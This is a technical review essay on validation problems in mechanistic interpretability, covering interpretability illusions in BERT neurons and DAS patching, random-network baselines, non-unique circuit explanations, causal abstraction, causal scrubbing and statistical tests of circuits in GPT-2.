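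Developers of new heat maps now sometimes run the randomisation test on their own methods, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The second paper found little similarity between its maps before and after the network's parameters were randomised, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a meaningless pattern computed from the parameters would also change when they did.

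### A neuron with three meanings

Researchers often work out what a neuron does by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* to study BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When they gave the model questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. The obvious label for the neuron would be "song titles".

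They then ran other texts through the same network. In Wikipedia passages, the neuron's top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set looked coherent on its own.

To see how common this was, two people examined sets of ten sentences from four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

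Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions too. A coherent set of top sentences therefore isn't evidence that a neuron is special, because most random directions also produce one. The researchers attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the network's activations, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each collection.

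Some meanings did hold more widely. Within a single collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily as a given neuron's activation increased in 23% to 30% of the cases tested. The share fell to 7.4% when a steady trend had to appear in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections.

The study covered only 25 neurons in one old model, and it looked at earlier layers only informally. Labels for a sparse autoencoder's features face the same risk because people assign them in the same way, even if single neurons are the wrong unit to study, as supporters of sparse autoencoders usually argue. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections of text.

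### A patch that opens its own pathway

Activation patching seems safer, because it changes the network and measures the effect. By 2023 researchers were patching single directions instead of whole components. They used methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. If patching a direction made the model behave as though a property of the input had changed, they concluded that the direction represented that property.

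Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one means computing

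$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ comes from the other input. Suppose the network is processing 1, the other input is 5, and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves $h_3$ alone. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has made the network act as if it had received the other input, without touching the only value that normally carries the signal. The disconnected value supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant one passed it on.

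Real networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for information about which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They searched the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference it removed. A score of 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name on average, and a higher score means it reversed that preference.

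| What they patched | In the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction keeps its effect in every version that should preserve it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output by itself is removed, and patching the whole MLP block makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The test sentences used new names, places and templates, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also report finding a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

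They found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their analysis offers a reason researchers can sometimes edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit can work by creating a pathway of this kind.

### The defence of the method

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the developers of DAS, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test for an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusions. In the small network, everyone agrees that $(0,0,1)$, the direction of $h_3$, is the faithful one. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with this remainder, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses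 80% of its effect.

The definition of a patch requires a direction of length one, and that figure comes from using the shortened direction without rescaling it. Rescaled to $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, the direction raises the output by the full 4, to 5. But the misleading direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. Wu and colleagues' broader point therefore still holds in a different form, because the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. Their argument relies on the real models, where an entire MLP block has little effect.

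Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, each direction came from a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only bring in the other prompt's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

The two groups got nearly the same measurements on the indirect-object task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP block. They too concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone was fooled. A researcher who had seen only the 46.7% could have been fooled, but comparing it with the result of patching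 the whole block would quickly have given them reason to doubt it.

### Scores that depend on the method

The same patch scored 46.7% when measured by the share of the logit difference it removed, and 4.2% on the other measure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components that each remove half of the logit difference would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can make a trivial change look large. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference without changing the model's answer.

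Neither measure is wrong, but reporting only one would leave a very different impression from reporting only the other. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that this is a general problem in the search for circuits. Switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the order in which components seem to matter. The altered prompts that supply the foreign activations can also push a network into states it never normally enters, which may be the only reason a component seems important.

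A common way to evaluate an image heat map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and measure how quickly the classifier's score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 heat-map methods this way on over 2,000 photographs, and found that their ranking changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

They also proved that this happens in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.1 and weight 2, and another has brightness 0.9 and weight 1. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 0.2 and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first seems more important. A method that multiplies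 weight by brightness therefore scores better when pixels are set to zero, while a method that looks only at weights scores better when noise is added.

A better replacement value may not solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that remove information well also produce images unlike any the classifier saw in training. Their own replacement improves on this trade-off. Circuit researchers face the same choice when they ablate the rest of a network, so the practical rule is to report a result under several reasonable replacements.

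### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to track the task. The cause was a statistical mistake. If researchers run 100 independent tests and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they should expect five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is

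$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

A brain scan involves many such tests. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, but the analysis of the salmon's scan omitted it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random parameters. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews and tests many separate activation patterns for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations pass the usual 5% threshold, as they would by chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. A probe trained on the same random network also predicts the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

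The paper therefore compares trained networks with random ones. It trains a probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies, and counts the copies $K$ on which the probe does at least as well. The result is significant if

$$p = \frac{1 + K}{100 + 1}$$

is small, usually below 0.05. Three experiments gave three different answers.

Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but on none of the layers were they significantly better than probes on copies with random weights. This is probably because a random network still produces different numbers for different words, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible" and which go with "wonderful".

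For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already present in the list of numbers that represents each word before the first layer.

The third experiment revisits a claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. The random copies kept the trained model's initial word representations, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38% after a pass through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the gap was about 25 times the typical variation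 between random copies. The claim still holds, but much of the location information was already in the initial word representations.

These experiments test probes on small, old models. BERT may also have learned something about sentiment even though it didn't beat its random copies. Its advantage grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed this advantage. Still, a probe's score means little until someone compares it with the score on a suitable random network.

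Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that these tools produce features that seem interpretable even from transformers with random parameters. Many people had treated readable features as a sign that an autoencoder had recovered what a model learned. But if random layers preserve the identity of words, a feature that responds to one word or topic could appear even when the model has learned nothing, and its label would describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

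The features of trained models may still be meaningful. They might be more abstract than those of random networks, or changing them might alter the output as their labels predict. Researchers have since proposed better-validated autoencoders and comparisons with random baselines. A feature can be readable without having come from training, so the useful measurement is how much more the trained network provides than a random one.

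### What simple controls miss

Most of these controls need little computing power. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations takes one run of the model or less, and that 20 random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level. A university group that has already stored activations from a large model can reuse them, so limited computing power is not a good reason to skip these checks.

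Such checks are still not routine in mechanistic interpretability. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. The common pitfalls they list include failing to test a method on random models or scrambled labels, and showing results only on favourable examples. They are arguing for a new reviewing system, which gives them a reason to stress the gaps. But they were repeating advice about random models that was already eight years old.

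Testing on a second dataset shows that the label on neuron 221 is false, and comparison with a random network reveals the problem with the sentiment probe. These checks miss other errors. The misleading direction in GPT-2 kept working on new names and templates, and Makelov and colleagues suspected it because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which components mattered. Without that earlier work, they would have had less reason to suspect it. A probe can also score higher on the trained network than on every random copy, even if the network never uses the information the probe finds. No control can settle whether a circuit counts as important when it shifts the logits or only when it changes the answer, because that depends on the claim being made.

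Some errors also remain no matter how much data a researcher collects. If a model has two copies of the same circuit, an explanation that covers only one copy can still predict every output correctly.

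## Can incompatible explanations pass the same test?

A model can contain two pathways that reach the same answers by different methods. Two researchers may then report different algorithms, and both explanations may pass the same test. When a model instead has two copies of the same circuit, a researcher who finds only one still describes the right algorithm.

This is a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the standard researchers have chosen.

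### One network, two algorithms

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network computes

$$y = 0.5\,(\text{OR} - \text{AND}) + 0.5\,\big((a \text{ and not } b) + (b \text{ and not } a)\big)$$

and answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.25. OR is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND is 1 if both are.

| $a$, $b$ | First half | Second half | $y$ | Answer |
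|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either half alone gets all four answers right, because 0.5 is above the threshold. A researcher who keeps only the first half will report that the network checks for at least one 1 and then rules out the case of two, while one who keeps only the second half will report that it detects each of the two combinations with exactly one 1 separately. Both explanations score 100%, though they describe different intermediate steps.

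The completeness test of Wang and colleagues exposes the problem when the experimenter removes the first half from both the circuit and the network. A circuit consisting only of that half then always answers 0, but the network still gets every answer right.

Which parts appear to matter also depends on the experiment. Ablating either half of this network changes no answers, which could suggest that neither half does anything, but restoring either half after ablating both brings back every answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this as a general feature of parallel pathways, where restoring parts of a damaged network reveals every pathway but damaging parts of a working network reveals only the output. The pattern is reversed when the parts work in series.

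### Circuits that look complete

Some harder cases remain after this check. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Their program searches the model's roughly 32,500 connections for a small set that can do the task when all the others are set to zero. It then searches again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

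Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 on average. Switching off the first circuit and leaving everything else on reduced accuracy to 46.2%, and doing the same with the second reduced it to 45.8%. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so each circuit appears to contain everything the model needs.

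This is odd, because switching off the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. The second circuit works alone but fails when the first is switched off and the rest of the model stays on. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the thousands of other connections interfere when they are on. Chen and colleagues found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more circuits. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three. I think this makes interference more likely, though it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

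Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives coexist in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their experiments don't quite establish this. Each circuit ran with about 96% of the model's connections silenced, and a search over 32,500 on-off switches may assemble a pathway that the intact model never relies on. Makelov and colleagues had a similar worry about the directions they criticised. The full definition of completeness also requires many ablations besides switching off the whole circuit, and these circuits might fail some of them.

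### Counting every explanation

GPT-2 has too many possible circuits to test them all, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

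Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They searched it in two ways.

- Starting with circuits, they ran every possible subset of the network on its own and kept those that made no errors. There were 85. They then tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in total.
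- Starting with algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping values between inputs, a method explained below. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements between them.

Another of their XOR networks shows how a neuron can have more than one label. One neuron's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. If the boundary between "on" and "off" is at 0.321, the neuron is on only for "neither", but if it is at −0.003, the neuron is on for "not both". A second neuron in the same layer follows the same pattern. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets of labels. In half of them, the first neuron is "not both" and the second is "neither", and in the other half these labels are swapped.

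The totals exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations. Two of the algorithms that passed in this network use the same neurons and differ only in whether one neuron represents "both" or "not both" and another represents "either" or "neither". The perfect circuits can also include two versions of the same circuit, one with a harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues judged circuits only by their outputs, so either half of the toy network would have passed, and a completeness test might have eliminated many of the 85. But they report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and their search also missed any gate spread over several neurons.

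As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

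Findings from tiny networks may not apply to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that researchers can measure the ambiguity case by case.

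Separately trained networks can also behave identically but use different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a repeated XOR. All 30 were 100% accurate. A group of units counted as carrying the running answer if swapping its values between inputs succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

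### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction tests an explanation more strictly, because it also checks the intermediate steps. An experimenter changes corresponding parts of a network and a simpler algorithm, then checks whether both respond in the same way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1.

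1. Write down the algorithm. Here, $B_1$ is true if the first two inputs are equal, and $B_2$ is true if the last two are. The algorithm answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.
2. Map its variables to activations. Two neurons in the network compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Their activations are equal only when the first two inputs are equal, so the map treats $B_1$ as true when the two activations match.
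3. Swap a value in the algorithm. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both variables are true and the answer is "yes". On 1, 0, 0, 0, $B_1$ is false. Putting that value of $B_1$ into the first run changes the answer to "no".
4. Make the same swap in the network. The two neurons are both 0 in the first run and have the values 1 and 0 in the second. The experimenter copies the 1 and 0 into the first run and checks whether the network now answers "no" as well.

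The fourth step is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm now predicts the result. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the two agree. If $X$ is the set of inputs, the score for one variable is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A(b \leftarrow s) = N(b \leftarrow s)\big],$$

where $A(b \leftarrow s)$ is the algorithm's answer to input $b$ after its variable takes the value it has for input $s$, and $N(b \leftarrow s)$ is the network's answer after the matching swap. The bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. For large models, researchers use a random sample of pairs.

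The toy XOR network has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs. Suppose the algorithm is OR minus AND, and the map matches its OR to the OR in the first half of the network. The algorithm and the network agree on 14 of the 16 swaps, a score of 87.5%. Both failures occur when $b$ has exactly one 1 and $s$ has none. The algorithm's OR becomes 0, so it outputs 0, but the second half of the network keeps $y$ at 0.5, so the network outputs 1. Requiring a perfect score would therefore rule out this incomplete explanation.

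### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

The score depends heavily on the map. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function $\phi$, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_b), \phi(h_s))\big).$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations for the two inputs. Distributed alignment search, the method discussed in the previous section, uses a linear $\phi$, essentially a rotation. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

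- The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one by one, as with pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would make the network produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable in the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
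- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the table can list the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the reverse function can supply an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself then performs the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but recognise that some networks violate the second or third. They describe the perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting.

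Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task resembled the equality example above, with a list of four numbers in place of each input. Linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network does the comparison. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. They also exceeded 80% on a network with random parameters. But one algorithm, which copies the first input and then does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it.

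The other main experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a complex map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. A linear map's score followed the model's progress more closely.

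These scores came from new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training examples. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, accuracy was low. I think this result is as important as the theorem, which shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from a limited set of examples will work on others. A test with new names would have exposed the false match.

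### What the replies concede

The most direct reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Interpretability researchers usually allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Philosophers faced a similar problem with brains and computers. According to Geiger and colleagues, early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

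This makes the result depend on an assumption that the swaps don't test. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, so a linear map could miss something real. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find a variable that isn't there, by combining causally unrelated features to imitate the one a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, since the real feature may be non-linear.

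Researchers can also restrict where the network may represent the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm may agree under matching interventions even if nobody can say where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

None of these restrictions would narrow the explanations of the toy XOR network to one algorithm, because the network contains both pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. Restricting the allowed explanations helps with underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as removing one half of the toy network.

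Other researchers accept a class of equivalent explanations. Chen and colleagues say that each circuit they found is one valid realisation among many, and should not be called *the* mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also treats circuits and maps as non-unique, and compares networks through more abstract representations of their circuits. A 2023 study cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives some support for looking at this more abstract level. It found that small networks trained on an algebra task consistently used the same general algorithm, although their specific representations varied with the random starting values.

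However, the explanation then no longer identifies which parts matter. Someone who wants to stop the toy network from computing XOR needs to know about both halves, because disabling only one does not stop it. Researchers also have to decide what counts as equivalent. If matching outputs are enough, the two halves of the toy network are equivalent, and the explanation reduces to saying that the network computes XOR.

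Several descriptions can also be true at once. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The toy network does carry out both algorithms. The neuron with two possible labels is similar, because "neither" and "not both" both simplify an activation that falls as the number of 1s rises.

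Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. In 2025 a third study concluded that both were partly correct, but that they had been impossible to compare directly because their methods differed.

Anyone who takes this view has to stop claiming that a successful explanation rules out its rivals, and still needs a way to reject false explanations. The untrained Pythia models couldn't do the indirect-object task at all, so the algorithm that matched them perfectly was not a true description of what they were doing.

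## Can stricter tests decide between explanations?

The indirect-object paper mostly tests one claim at a time, such as which heads matter or what one class of heads copies. An explanation can pass each of these tests and still fail as a whole, because small errors in its parts add up. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a way to test all the claims in an explanation together.

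### Changing everything that shouldn't matter

Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations should make no difference. Suppose a network takes three numbers and answers "true" if the first or second is above 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C does nothing useful. She should be able to replace A's activation while the network processes (5, 6, 7) with the one from (8, 0, 4), because both inputs begin with a number above 3. She can't do the same for B, since 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. C can take its activation from any input.

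Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps in a single run, working back from the output and picking a random permitted source each time. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the share of performance that survives,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the network's average error and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its error when someone has shuffled the correct answers. Redwood Research prefers swapped activations to zeros or averages because they keep the normal range of values and remove only the link to the current input.

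One trial used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The explanation was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the team added an account of how the first two heads get their information, the model kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both accounts. The most detailed version mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

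More detailed explanations score lower because they permit more swaps. An explanation that treats the whole network as a single part permits no swaps and scores 100%, so the percentages are useful only for comparing similarly detailed explanations. The same problem arose in a second trial, which tested the idea that induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The simplest version of this account preserved only 35% of the performance. The team raised that to 86% by letting the heads compare three tokens in a row and receive information by more routes, but each addition also ruled out some swaps.

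One author later admitted, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have made the explanation seem basically correct, but an explanation with a lower score could be anything from a useful approximation to useless.

The procedure visits each part of an explanation once for every route from that part to the output, so it takes more computation when the parts are densely connected. If an explanation has four parts in each of ten layers, and each part feeds all four in the next layer, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, routes. Explanations of large models could easily be bigger than that. The method also needs inputs that match on exactly the right property, and a collection of real text may contain only one sentence with a particular name in three particular places.

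A more serious objection is that false explanations can pass. If two properties always occur together in the test data, scrubbing gives the same result whichever one the explanation says a part detects. An explanation may also omit parts that suppress a behaviour, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2. Scrambling those heads can improve performance, which hides errors elsewhere in the explanation. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to an explanation wherever this would change the score most.

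Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, wrote in a later review that it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. A commenter replied that people had used the method with some success on very small models.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

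A score is easier to interpret if researchers decide beforehand what to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

- Equivalence: on a random test sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. The team allowed the chance of winning to lie between 40% and 60%.
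- Independence: once the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship with that of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured what happened when they removed a connection from one of those.

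The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. One of these, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in a description of a computer function. Another, the greater-than circuit, completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

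| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Built to compute how often a symbol occurs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits from GPT-2 small, the only model here trained on a large body of ordinary text for general use, failed every strict test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. This is compatible with the minimality that Wang and colleagues reported, because they tested whole heads and counted a head as necessary if removing it made a difference when at least one set of other heads was already missing.

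The published circuits did better on two looser tests. The first checks whether a circuit matches the model better than random circuits do, and the second checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random connections. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary, even though they fall short of the ideal.

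The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored 3 points too high on half the sentences and 3 points too low on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the strict tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

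The choice of replacement values also affects the results here. When the team used activations from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when the team used zeros instead.

None of the tests requires searching through all possible circuits, which reduces the computation needed. But the minimality test used 10,000 randomly chosen connections for each GPT-2 circuit, and the experimenter has to run the circuit with and without each one. With 100 test sentences, that would mean two million runs. On a model with 405 billion parameters, a group would need to keep all the weights loaded throughout, and someone would first have to find a circuit worth testing.

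Like the three formulas of Wang and colleagues, the tests say nothing about what each part does.

### Stating the question before looking for the answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts such tests into a broader scheme, which treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers specify three things:

- the questions $\mu$ that the explanation should answer, and how much weight each one gets;
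- the set of candidate explanations $\mathcal{E}$;
- a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is.

The error of a candidate $e$ is then its average over the questions,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

A small example from the paper shows why the choice of questions matters. A network receives $X$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It copies $X$ to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of these parts and fixes the others at 0. The table below shows each candidate's error when the only question is about ordinary behaviour, and when further questions ask what happens if someone sets A or B to 0 or 1. The last column weights all five questions equally, a choice made here for illustration.

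| Circuit | Ordinary behaviour only | With questions about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits do equally well on the ordinary question. Choosing the simplest would eliminate the only complete circuit and still leave a tie between A and B, which nothing can break because the two parts are interchangeable. Adding the extra questions leaves only one circuit.

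Under this scheme, a paper would report the error of its best explanation, how much the result varies across datasets and repeated runs, and how it compares with results from random networks. If several explanations do equally well, the paper would list them all. It would also state whether it claims to describe, predict or causally explain the network's behaviour. Researchers could skip the notation as long as they stated their questions, candidates and measure.

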